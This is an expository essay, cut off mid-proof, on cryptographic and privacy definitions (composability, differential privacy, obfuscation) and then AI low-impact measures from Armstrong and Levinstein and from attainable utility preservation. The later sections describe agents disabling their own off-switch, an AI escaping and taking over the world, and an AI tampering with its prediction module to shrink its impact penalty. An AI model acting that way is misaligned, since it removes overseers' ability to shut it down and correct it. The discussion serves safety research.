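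The example is artificial, and some ways of encrypting a key are harmless. Black and colleagues noted that nobody could say in general which ones are insecure. They added that many protocol designers treat encryption as an abstract operation, and at that level nothing is obviously wrong with encrypting a key. They wanted a definition that would justify this view.

In this version of the game, the adversary submits a function g instead of a message. The challenger applies g to the secret keys and encrypts either the result or a string of zeros of the same length. The adversary has to tell which one was encrypted. It can request the encryption of a key, of a key with every bit reversed, or of two keys XORed together, without knowing any of the keys.

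The new interface needed its own restriction. An adversary could choose a g that returns 1 if the first bit of the key is 1, and 00 if it is 0. Encryption doesn't hide the length of a message, so the length of the ciphertext would reveal the bit, and 128 such requests would reveal a 128-bit key. No scheme could meet the definition if this were allowed, so Black and colleagues required g's output to have the same length for every key.

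They knew of no scheme that provably met it under ordinary assumptions, so they gave a simple one in the random-oracle model, which replaces a hash function with an imaginary, perfectly random function that everyone can query. The sender picks a random string R and sends it with H(K followed by R) ⊕ M, where H is the random function, K is the key and M is the message. For a k-bit key and q queries, the adversary's advantage is at most q²/2ᵏ⁻². With a 128-bit key and 2⁴⁰ queries, this bound is 2⁻⁴⁶.

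### Secure protocols that fail together

Even the games with extra queries usually describe a single system by itself. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* (2006) gives an example in which a secure protocol destroys the secrecy of a one-time pad.

Two people run a protocol that gives them a shared secret key. Someone adds an instruction: if a party who already has the key receives a message equal to it, that party answers "yes", and otherwise "no". By itself, this is harmless, because an attacker has almost no chance of guessing a long random key. Now the two people use the key as a one-time pad for an order to a broker. Suppose, with a key shortened to two bits, that "buy" is 01, "sell" is 10 and the key is 11. The attacker intercepts the ciphertext, XORs it with 01 and sends the result to one of the parties:

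- if the order was "buy", the ciphertext is 10, the attacker sends 11, and the answer is "yes";
- if the order was "sell", the ciphertext is 01, the attacker sends 00, and the answer is "no".

The attacker learns the order either way. The pad used a fresh random key once, as Shannon required, and the key exchange met its definition of security. But the pad's definition leaves out attackers who can test guesses about the key, and the key exchange's definition doesn't cover later uses of the key. Canetti remarks that some prominent definitions of key exchange allowed this flaw.

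Another of his examples concerns the adversary's goal in the threat model. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder first publishes a commitment, a value that hides the bid but prevents the bidder from changing it later. In one well-known scheme, the bidder commits to a bid x by publishing c = gˣhʳ, where g and h are public and r is random. The commitment reveals nothing about x, even to someone with unlimited computing power. But a rival can publish c·g, which is a valid commitment to x + 1. When the first bidder reveals x = 500 and r, the rival reveals 501 and the same r, and wins.

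The rival learned nothing about the bid before it was public, so secrecy held. The auction also needed the bids to be independent, but nobody had listed that as a goal. Cryptographers call this requirement non-malleability.

One way to deal with such problems is to add each one to the definition as it turns up. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, points out that this had already happened to encryption, commitments, key exchange and several other tasks. He notes that it makes definitions increasingly complicated and still covers only known concerns. He proposed a general definition that compares the real protocol with an ideal process in which a completely trusted party performs the task. For key exchange, the trusted party gives both users the same random key.

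A protocol meets his definition if, for every attacker on the real protocol, there is a simulated attacker on the ideal process such that no outside observer can tell the two situations apart. This observer, which he calls the environment, stands for everything outside the protocol, including other protocols and their users. It supplies the inputs to the protocol's own users, sees their outputs and can exchange information with the attacker at any time.

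The key exchange with the extra instruction fails this test. The environment sees the key as soon as the users have it, and gives the attacker either the key or a random string to send to one of them. In the real protocol, that user answers "yes" to the key and "no" to the random string. The simulated attacker has to produce the same answer but doesn't have the key, so it can only guess. An earlier definition let the environment see the outputs only after the protocol had ended, when it was too late to feed the key back in.

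Canetti proved that a protocol that meets the definition remains secure when combined with any number of others, including ones designed after the proof was written. The definition is so strong that, for some tasks, no protocol can meet it without outside help, such as a random public string that everybody trusts. In *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation*, Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002) showed how to meet it for any joint computation with such help, however many participants are corrupt.

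The environment stands in for all other protocols, so the model doesn't have to list them. But the environment communicates only through channels that the model contains, so the modeler still has to add running times and radio signals explicitly.

### The dispute over provable security

In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) examined several typical proofs and concluded that the theorem-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. In some cases, they were convinced by intuitive arguments against the formal conclusion.

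Goldreich read the article when it appeared online in 2006 and called these claims "utterly wrong". He held that rigorous analysis matters more in cryptography than in any other field because intuition is especially unreliable there. Adversaries deliberately create conditions outside the ordinary ones that shape a designer's intuition.

Goldreich objected in particular to a kind of argument he found throughout Koblitz and Menezes's paper. They take a scheme that has been proven secure, change it slightly, perhaps by leaving out one bit or replacing a random oracle with a real hash function, and infer that the new scheme must be secure too. Goldreich replied that nobody understands why the original scheme is secure except through the proof, and the proof may depend on exactly what they changed.

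By this standard, the scheme of Black and colleagues has passed a useful check, but nobody knows whether it is secure with an actual hash function. Goldreich wanted cryptographers to abandon random oracles because people were mistaking a passed check for proof of security. He compared random oracles to the bronze serpent that Moses made to cure snakebites, which a later king destroyed because people were worshipping it.

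When a scheme with a proof fails, Goldreich usually blames the definition. One of his examples is a definition that calls encryption secure if nobody can find the key. A cipher that ignores its key and sends the message unencrypted meets this definition. He also mentions the requirement that nobody can recover the whole message, which Goldwasser and Micali had already found too weak. People proved schemes secure under definitions like these, and others later broke the schemes.

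Richard Lipton describes an even emptier definition in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010). A colleague had a formula that he believed meant his operating system had no leaks. Lipton proved that the formula was true of every function, so it implied nothing about the operating system. The colleague said they would have to find another formula. Lipton still thought that Koblitz had raised serious points.

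In *Another Look at Security Definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes (2011) later examined the definitions used for digital signatures, secret-key encryption and leakage resilience, and found a surprising amount of uncertainty about which definitions were right. They argued that even the elegant ones failed to account for many types of attack. This is close to Goldreich's diagnosis, but he wanted researchers to improve the definitions, whereas Koblitz and Menezes wanted people to put less trust in proofs based on them.

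Bleichenbacher's attack supports Goldreich's position. The padding standard had no security proof, and a definition that would have ruled out the standard had been available for years. Goldreich mentions that people dismissed chosen-ciphertext attacks as contrived before such attacks harmed real systems. He also claims that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous proofs, though he gives no figures. Kocher's attack is better evidence for the other side, because a proof about what an algorithm outputs would not have protected a device that revealed its key through timing.

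A proof also helps people investigate after a system has failed, as Wentworth pointed out in his reply to the commenter who had separated the two kinds of failure. If the proof is correct but its conclusion is false for a real system, at least one of its assumptions must be false for that system. When an attacker reads a message encrypted with a one-time pad, investigators can look for a reused key, a key that was not random, or another source of information.

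## When secrecy must coexist with usefulness

A cipher has to hide the content of a message from everyone without the key, so nobody needs to decide how much an eavesdropper may learn. Many other systems have to be useful to the same people they keep secrets from. A census bureau publishes statistics for people to learn from, and a software company's programs have to run on its customers' computers. In both cases, researchers defined a goal similar to semantic security, then proved that no system could achieve it in general.

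### Dalenius's aim

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius defined a published statistic as disclosing something about a person if it lets anyone determine a fact about that person more accurately than they could without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, credits him with the aim that nobody should learn anything about an individual from a database that they couldn't learn without it. But Dalenius thought that eliminating disclosure was "not operationally feasible" because it would restrict the published statistics too much (quoted in Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017, *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*).

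Dwork uses a person's height to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose people consider their exact height private, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little about her height until the adversary looks up the average. If the average is 66 inches, Gross is 64 inches tall. The database has exposed a private fact about her, even if her own height isn't in it.

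Few people have such a convenient clue, but Dwork and Moni Naor proved that one exists for every useful database. They assume only that the database lets people learn answers they couldn't have predicted, and that some sensitive fact y is hard to guess without a clue. The proof uses the answers as a one-time pad:

1. Someone who knows the whole database derives from the answers a string r that is as long as y and almost uniformly random.
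2. This person gives the adversary the clue z = y ⊕ r.
3. Without the database, the adversary learns almost nothing about y from z, because r hides it.
4. With the database, the adversary can derive r from the answers and compute z ⊕ r = y.

Suppose a patient's diagnosis has the code 101, and a hospital publishes a table reporting 412, 97 and 305 cases of three diseases. With 0 for even and 1 for odd, the counts give the string 011, which is random if nobody could have predicted which counts would be odd. The clue is then 101 ⊕ 011 = 110, which reveals the diagnosis only to someone who has seen the table.

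Real answers are only partly unpredictable, so the proof condenses a long list of them into a shorter, nearly random string r. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent the attack, because an error-correcting code lets the adversary derive the same r as long as the noisy answers stay close to the truth. Limiting the adversary's computing power doesn't help either, because the calculations are easy once someone has found a sensitive fact to hide in the clue.

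Semantic security tolerates any prior knowledge about the message, but the same requirement cannot be met for a database that must also be useful. Dwork explains that a cipher's intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not, whereas the analyst and the adversary use the database in the same way and may be the same person. The adversary can therefore learn whatever the analyst learns and combine it with prior knowledge to infer something private.

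Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that their adversary is arguably contrived, but conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Some ordinary examples support them. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) points out that a simple statistic about Maine's population lets anyone infer, with 90 percent certainty, that a randomly chosen resident is non-Hispanic White. By Dalenius's criterion, this could count as a disclosure about people who never answered the census, even though a census exists to provide such facts.

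Other disclosures depend on a person's own data. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) considers an adversary who knows everyone's data except one person's. If an office publishes the exact average salary of its ten employees, nine of them can pool their salaries and work out the tenth. The tenth employee could have prevented this by staying out of the average, but Gross had no way to protect herself.

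### Differential privacy

Differential privacy covers the salary and deliberately leaves out the height. It compares what happens with and without one person's data. Let R be a randomized procedure that takes a data set and publishes something about it. R is ε-differentially private if, for every two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[R(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(D₂) ∈ S].

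The probabilities come only from R's coin tosses, so the definition assumes nothing about the data or what the adversary knows. The bound also holds when D₁ and D₂ are swapped, so one person's record cannot raise or lower the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε.

The guarantee extends to whatever people later do with the output. Let g be any further processing, such as rounding the results, combining them with voter records or running an attack on a supercomputer. For any set T of final results, let S contain every output r for which g(r) is in T. Then

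Pr[g(R(D₁)) ∈ T] = Pr[R(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(D₂) ∈ S] = e^ε · Pr[g(R(D₂)) ∈ T].

If g is randomized, this holds for each possible outcome of its coin tosses, and therefore on average. So post-processing can't weaken the guarantee, provided that g doesn't use the original data again. For example, if an insurer uses the published statistics to decide whether to cover Gross, her presence in the data changes her chance of a refusal by a factor of at most e^ε. The data processing inequality established the corresponding property for perfect secrecy.

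A negligible ε, which cryptographers would prefer, would make the output useless. As in the hybrid argument, we can turn any database of 1,000 people into any other by changing one record at a time, and each change multiplies probabilities by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.00001, the total factor is at most e^0.01, or about 1.01. Even two databases with nothing in common would then produce almost the same distribution of outputs, so people could learn almost nothing from either. Dwork accepts that the protection breaks down for large groups, since the database is supposed to reveal information about them.

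### Randomized response with ε = ln 3

In 1965, long before differential privacy was defined, the statistician S. L. Warner introduced a method that satisfies the definition. In a common version, an interviewer asks a sensitive question, such as whether someone has evaded taxes, and each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, while those who get tails toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

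| True answer | Chance of answering "yes" | Chance of answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| No | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each answer is at most three times as likely under one true value as under the other. Since 3 = e^(ln 3), the method has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The interviewer can still estimate how common tax evasion is. If a share p of the population has evaded taxes, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 people have evaded taxes. About 2,250 of them will answer "yes", along with about 1,750 of the other 7,000, for a total of about 4,000, or 40 percent. Doubling that percentage and subtracting 50 gives the correct 30 percent. The coin tosses typically cause an error of 0.87 percentage points in the estimate.

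A "yes" doesn't prove anything about the person who gave it, which *Privacy in Statistics and Machine Learning Lecture 4* describes as a sort of plausible deniability, but it is still evidence. If an acquaintance thought there was a 10 percent chance that someone had evaded taxes (odds of 1 to 9), hearing "yes" would triple the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. Under perfect secrecy, the probability would stay at 10 percent.

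The estimate can be much more accurate if people trust someone to hold their true answers. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) describes a server that computes the exact result and adds random noise before publishing it. For a count, the noise x has a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Adding or removing one person changes the true count by at most 1, so it changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = ln 3, the published number of tax evaders is typically off by 1.3 people, compared with 87 people for randomized response.

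### What the choice of ε leaves to judgment

The definition gives no value for ε. In a survey of 10,000 people by randomized response, with the share of truthful answers adjusted to match ε, the choice has these consequences:

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | A 10 percent suspicion can rise to | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 percent | 10 percentage points |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 3 | 25 percent | 0.87 points |
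| 5 | 148 | 94 percent | 0.08 points |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96 percent | 0.007 points |

Every row satisfies the definition, although the last one offers hardly any privacy. The definition doesn't determine how to weigh the accuracy of the statistic against the harm to the people whose data it uses, so somebody has to decide. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* similarly asks whether letting someone infer a census response with 99 or 95 percent certainty is a disclosure, if 99.99999 percent certainty is. According to *Lecture 26 differential privacy*, practical applications tend to err in favor of accuracy. A product's users may not even know the value of ε. Tschantz and colleagues mention researchers who tried to work out Apple's ε from the compiled code and configuration files of its operating system.

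The choice also has to cover everything published about the same people, because the values of ε add up. Someone who answers the tax question ten times, with new coin tosses each time, has a total ε of 10 ln 3, and the largest factor is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. An agency therefore needs a limit on the total ε of all its publications, including ones it hasn't planned yet.

Designers must also decide what counts as one person's data. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. If they were certain to have the same status, two "yes" answers by randomized response would multiply the odds that Ada has the disease by 9, raising a 10 percent suspicion to 50 percent. Social networks raise the same problem. When Bob joins a network and introduces Alice to Charlie, their link results partly from Bob's joining, but it isn't in Bob's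 record.

Since 2011, several papers have used such cases to argue that differential privacy implicitly assumes that people's data are independent. Tschantz and colleagues reply that the definition limits the causal effect of changing one record on the output, and that this limit holds however the records are related. Independence is needed only for the stronger claim that the output reveals little about the person. They appear to be right about the mathematics, but many people probably expect the stronger guarantee when they hear "privacy". Frank McSherry, one of the definition's inventors, has questioned whether they are entitled to expect it. He distinguishes secrets "from you", which differential privacy protects, from secrets "about you", which it does not.

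Researchers have trained a neural network to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If they had trained it with differential privacy, each participant's data would have had little influence on the network. But anyone with a photograph of a participant, or of someone who had refused to take part, could still use the network to predict that person's orientation.

### Programs as black boxes

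An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand the code. A good one could let companies sell software without revealing their methods. It might also turn a secret-key cipher into a public-key one, because the owner could publish an obfuscated encryption program with the key inside.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, examined the natural definition, which treats the obfuscated program as a virtual black box. Anything people can work out from its code, they should also be able to work out by running the program on inputs of their choice. In symbols, for every efficient adversary A there must be an efficient algorithm A′ such that, for every program P,

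|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[A′ᴾ(n) = 1]| ≤ μ(n).

O(P) is the obfuscated code, n is the length of P, and μ is a negligible function. The superscript means that A′ can run P but can't see its code. The definition has the same form as semantic security, with black-box access in place of prior knowledge. It is fairly modest, because A only has to answer one yes-or-no question about P.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their argument uses a program that people can run on its own code. In a simplified version, P contains three random 128-bit strings, α, β and s, and handles two kinds of request:

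- given a string x, P returns β if x = α, and "no" otherwise;
- given the code of a program Q, P runs Q on α for a generous but limited time, returns s if the result is β, and returns "no" otherwise.

An attacker who has O(P) runs it on its own code. Since O(P) behaves exactly like P, it returns β on input α, so the test succeeds and the attacker receives s. The attacker doesn't need to understand the code, and the attack works against every obfuscator that preserves the program's behavior.

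Someone with only black-box access doesn't have the code to submit. They can get an answer other than "no" only by guessing α or by submitting a program that happens to output β. A billion attempts have about a 2⁻⁹⁸ chance of success. Anyone with the code can therefore learn the first bit of s, while everyone else can guess it barely better than chance, which contradicts the definition.

P has no practical use, but Barak and colleagues extended the result to more useful programs. They constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure when attackers have only black-box access, but anyone with a working implementation, however it is written, can recover the key. This rules out a general method for turning secret-key ciphers into public-key ones, although some programs can still be hidden.

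Dwork and Naor noticed a similarity to their own theorem and called it "intriguing, albeit superficial". The proofs are different, but both attacks rely on something the designer can't remove. The database has to provide unpredictable answers, and the program has to run. Neither system has a key that separates the legitimate user from the attacker.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator O meets it if, for any two programs P₀ and P₁ of the same length that give the same output on every input, no efficient adversary can tell O(P₀) from O(P₁) noticeably better than by guessing. For example, P₀ might compute (x + 1)² and P₁ might compute x² + 2x + 1.

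The self-submission attack doesn't contradict this definition. Every program that behaves like P reveals s when someone runs it on its own code, so the attack can't distinguish two such programs. An obfuscator with unlimited time can easily meet the definition for programs with fixed-length inputs. It goes through all programs of the right length in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that behaves like the original, so equivalent programs have the same obfuscated version.

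This slow obfuscator shows how little the definition guarantees. It hides which version the programmer started with, but the first program on the list might contain a secret key or a company's trade secret in readable form. A company that uses an indistinguishability obfuscator knows that its customers can't tell which of several equivalent programs it wrote, but it has no general assurance that they can't find out how the program works.

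The definition offers two kinds of indirect protection. First, O(P) is about as well hidden as the best-hidden equivalent program of the same length. Call that program P′, and suppose P is padded to match its length. Nobody can efficiently tell O(P) from O(P′), and O(P′) reveals no more than P′ does, because anyone who has P′ can obfuscate it. For some programs, though, even P′ reveals everything. Second, if some equivalent program of the same length doesn't contain a particular secret, O(P) can't usefully reveal that secret, because nobody can efficiently tell O(P) from the obfuscated version of that program. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters used this idea to build public-key encryption and several more exotic tools.

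For a long time, nobody knew whether an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator could exist. Many early candidates, from 2013 onward, relied on a new mathematical tool called multilinear maps, and attackers broke several versions of it. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, instead gave a construction whose security reduces to four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other purposes. Two concern systems of linear equations with errors, one concerns elliptic curves, and one concerns very simple generators of random-looking bits. The assumptions have to hold even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time, and a large quantum computer would break the one about elliptic curves. The construction's security is therefore conditional, as it is for ciphers that use short keys.

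### What the impossibility proofs contributed

Dalenius's aim and the virtual black box were both exact. A database that met the first would have withstood any attack, however ingenious, and a program that met the second would have withstood any efficient attack. Wentworth's acid test for a true name checks that whatever satisfies a definition also has the properties people expect. It would not have exposed the problem, because a database that publishes nothing satisfies Dalenius's aim and does protect everyone in it. If a definition is meant for systems that have a job to do, we also need to check that a system can satisfy it and still do the job.

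The two definitions failed for different reasons. The virtual black box describes what a software company wants, but no general method can provide it. Dalenius's aim, besides being unachievable, was wrong for a database because it counts what people learn from a census as a failure of privacy.

The proofs also showed researchers what they had to give up. Dalenius already suspected that his criterion was too strict, which might have led statisticians to look for an approximate version. Dwork and Naor's theorem also applies to approximate versions, and the example of Terry Gross suggested a narrower promise that covers only the effect of a person's own data. The proof by Barak and colleagues did not rule out a definition that compares equivalent programs with each other instead of with a black box. Both replacements protect less than people first wanted. A system with no effect on the world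 would be safe but useless, so researchers who try to define low impact for AI systems face the same conflict.

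## Defining low impact and boundaries by the absence of influence

Nobody can list everything that a powerful AI system should leave alone. Semantic security avoids a similar list by protecting every fact about a message, and some alignment researchers have tried to do the same for harm. They define a system that has almost no influence on the world, on the goals an agent could pursue in it, or across the boundary around a person, so that they don't have to name each harm.

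### Switching the AI on and off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider tasks such as filtering one account's spam or curing one patient's cancer. A very powerful system could stop the spam by shutting down the internet and destroy the cancer cells by killing the patient. A list of exceptions ("and don't kill anyone") would have to grow with the system's power. They instead give the system the utility function

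U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts. The designer puts an upper limit on u but not on R, so success at the task can never make up for an enormous impact.

R compares the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. The start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through and ¬X the event that the gas blocks it. The AI has low impact if the future looks much the same given X as given ¬X. This resembles the indistinguishability game. The secret is one bit, whether the AI was turned on, and the observer sees the future instead of a ciphertext.

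No AI could keep this bit secret from an observer who sees every atom. A running computer moves particles that would otherwise have stayed put, and the differences spread. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, is infinite here because X has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other. Small differences can also have large effects by chance. In one of the paper's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and so votes for Alice instead of Bob, which decides an election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, since anything could have swung an election that close.

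They therefore compare probabilities, and only for a long list of measurable quantities. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list might have billions of entries, so that an AI could hardly gain power without disturbing some of them. If V stands for all the values together, one version of the penalty is

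R = max over v of |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|.

This formula can miss large changes because it compares probabilities for only one complete set of values at a time. Suppose V consists of 100 yes-or-no facts that are independent coin tosses when the AI is off, so each combination has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An AI that fixes 60 of the facts leaves 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, each with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. The penalty is about 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion, although anyone who checked those 60 facts would be almost certain that the AI was on. Statistical distance, which adds up the differences across all combinations, is almost exactly 1 here, so using it would give a large penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein offer their formula only as one option that could work.

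Another of their measures uses detection directly. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace at all probably had very little impact. So they imagine an ideal reasoner who receives a growing random sample of data from, say, 50 years in the future. They ask what share of the data this reasoner needs before one answer to "was the AI on?" fits the data more than ten times as well as the other. An AI that has rebuilt the world leaves evidence everywhere, so a small share is enough. (The paper sets R equal to this share, but a penalty would have to fall as the share rises.)

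### An undetectable AI is useless

Suppose that the future really does look the same whether or not the AI came on. Let u be a user's benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose it depends only on the quantities in V. If V has the same distribution given X and given ¬X, then

E[u | X] = E[u | ¬X],

so the user gains nothing by switching the AI on. If the two distributions are a statistical distance δ apart, the user's expected gain is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, an AI could raise a patient's chance of recovery from 10 percent to 11 percent at most. The designers could leave the patient's health out of V, but then the AI could kill the patient without a penalty.

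Dalenius's aim for databases failed in much the same way. An AI's users live in the same world as the observer who tries to detect the AI, and they have no key that would let them benefit from it without the observer noticing.

One response is to start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe, because a million steps might change nothing and the next might lead straight to dangerous behavior. There may also be no safe setting, because the news that the AI did something could by itself affect economic policy and the future of AI research.

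Their alternative is to name a channel through which the AI may have an effect. Suppose it sends a message O, and a backup system sends a random message if the AI is off. The penalty then compares only worlds with the same message:

R = max over v of |P(V = v | X, O) − P(V = v | ¬X, O)|.

The AI is now penalized for building a factory or copying itself to other computers, because those changes would distinguish its world from one in which the same message, O, arrived by luck. But the penalty doesn't cover the effects of people reading O. If O contains instructions for a machine that later kills its builders, the builders die in both worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein call this an "unsafe output channel" and warn that the message can still be very dangerous.

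A narrower exemption covers a result instead of a message. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random choice replaces the recommendation if the AI is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the recommended stock did best. The penalty compares worlds with the AI on and off, but only those in which the owners announce success. Without the AI, they would do so one time in 1,000. The AI can make success far more likely, but a world in which it succeeds must resemble one in which the random choice happened to be the best stock. Sabotaging the other 999 companies would usually make those worlds differ. This works only for results that could plausibly have happened by chance and that people can announce clearly.

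### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to get a large effect from two systems that each have a small one. In their example, people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet is a large impact. So the people use two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and Bob calculates the vertical one, and each AI's objective covers only worlds in which the other is off.

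Suppose the laser has 1,000 settings in each direction, only one combination hits the asteroid, and a random setting replaces any missing coordinate.

| Who is on | Chance of hitting the asteroid |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Alice only | 1 in 1,000 |
| Bob only | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both | 1 |

In the worlds Alice cares about, the correct coordinate raises the chance of a hit by slightly less than 0.001, so even a strict penalty might allow it. The same holds for Bob. Each start signal has only a tiny chance of failing, so both AIs are almost certainly on and the laser hits. But if Alice tried to escape and take over the world, the effects would also appear in worlds without Bob, and the penalty would apply.

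As with the one-time pad whose key leaked, the two outputs together have an effect that neither has alone. The designers use this effect on purpose here, but it could also occur by accident, since neither AI's penalty measures what the two do together. Armstrong and Levinstein give the extreme example of the rule "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts", which counts as low impact for an AI that considers only the first half. They would like to exclude such artificial rules but have no easy way to tell them from natural ones.

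The scheme also requires that Alice and Bob never find out about each other. If the two robots met while each assumed that the other was off, they would have to explain away what they saw, and nobody knows what they would do.

Another problem in the paper is that the AI calculates R with its own predictions, so it could change a carelessly defined R by modifying its prediction module or that module's input data. A series of low-impact AIs might also have a large combined impact, which the designers could prevent by making each AI indifferent to the others. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch and would prefer a proof that no other problems remain. They write that patching stops only "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which is also how people came to trust the Vigenère cipher. Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023) still described a formal definition of low impact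 as elusive.

### Attainable utility preservation

Another approach measures impact by what an agent could still achieve afterward. An early candidate measure was empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its future observations. A designer could penalize an agent for having too much of it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, object that empowerment depends too heavily on how the designer encodes the actions. Empowerment also counts outcomes without weighing their importance. A panel with 1,000 buttons that each turn on a different lamp gives its user about 10 bits of empowerment, while a panel with one button that launches a missile and one that does nothing gives 1 bit.

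They propose attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals besides the task. For auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

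The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale(s) is the sum of all Qᵢ(s, ∅). An agent that breaks a vase loses the ability to achieve every goal that needs the vase, so the penalty is large even if the designer never thought of vases. Turner and colleagues hope that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it.

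The experiments on attainable utility preservation (AUP) used five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, save a vase from the end of a conveyor belt and then put it back, or block a pallet that was already on its way to someone. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions. A method passed if it achieved the best possible result.

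| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalty for losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

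Relative reachability, an earlier method, penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. It failed the vase test because it compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted. The vase would have broken in that world, so an agent that has saved it and collected its reward can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Armstrong and Levinstein's definition makes the same comparison, so this problem concerns it too. AUP avoids the problem by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

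AUP penalizes gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses, because a penalty for losses alone would do nothing to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. Disabling the switch makes the agent better able to achieve almost every goal, since it can achieve hardly anything once it is off.

The simple formula above still underestimates this gain. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with one point per step, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 point instead of roughly 250. The version of AUP that passed all five tests looks further ahead by comparing what happens if the agent does nothing for several steps after its action. A version without this change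 disabled the switch unless λ was greater than 1.

But with λ above 1, the agent never finished a task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve anything else, so the penalty equals the scale and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. This reward is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, and negative when λ is above 1.

The researchers chose the five side effects, and the agents that passed every test had perfect models of their tiny worlds. The results therefore resemble a cipher's record against known attacks. But the auxiliary goals contained no information about crates or people, and in one experiment as few as five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve many others.

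They also suggest lowering λ gradually until the agent does something useful, the procedure Armstrong and Levinstein had warned about. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) automates the adjustment of λ while the system runs. It also replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Somebody must still decide which outcomes are undesirable, and limiting their long-run rate does little to help if the first one is irreversible.

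### Whether every goal can be protected

AUP uses a sample of goals, whereas semantic security covers every function of the message. An agent that protected every goal could not change anything. Suppose that doing nothing leads to state s₀ and some action leads to a different state s₁. Consider a goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step spent in s₁. Let V(s) be the highest total reward attainable from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step.

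1. An agent in s₁ scores a point immediately, so V(s₁) ≥ 1.
2. An agent in s₀ needs at least one step to reach s₁, so V(s₀) ≤ γ · V(s₁).
3. Therefore V(s₁) − V(s₀) ≥ (1 − γ) · V(s₁) ≥ 1 − γ, which is greater than zero.

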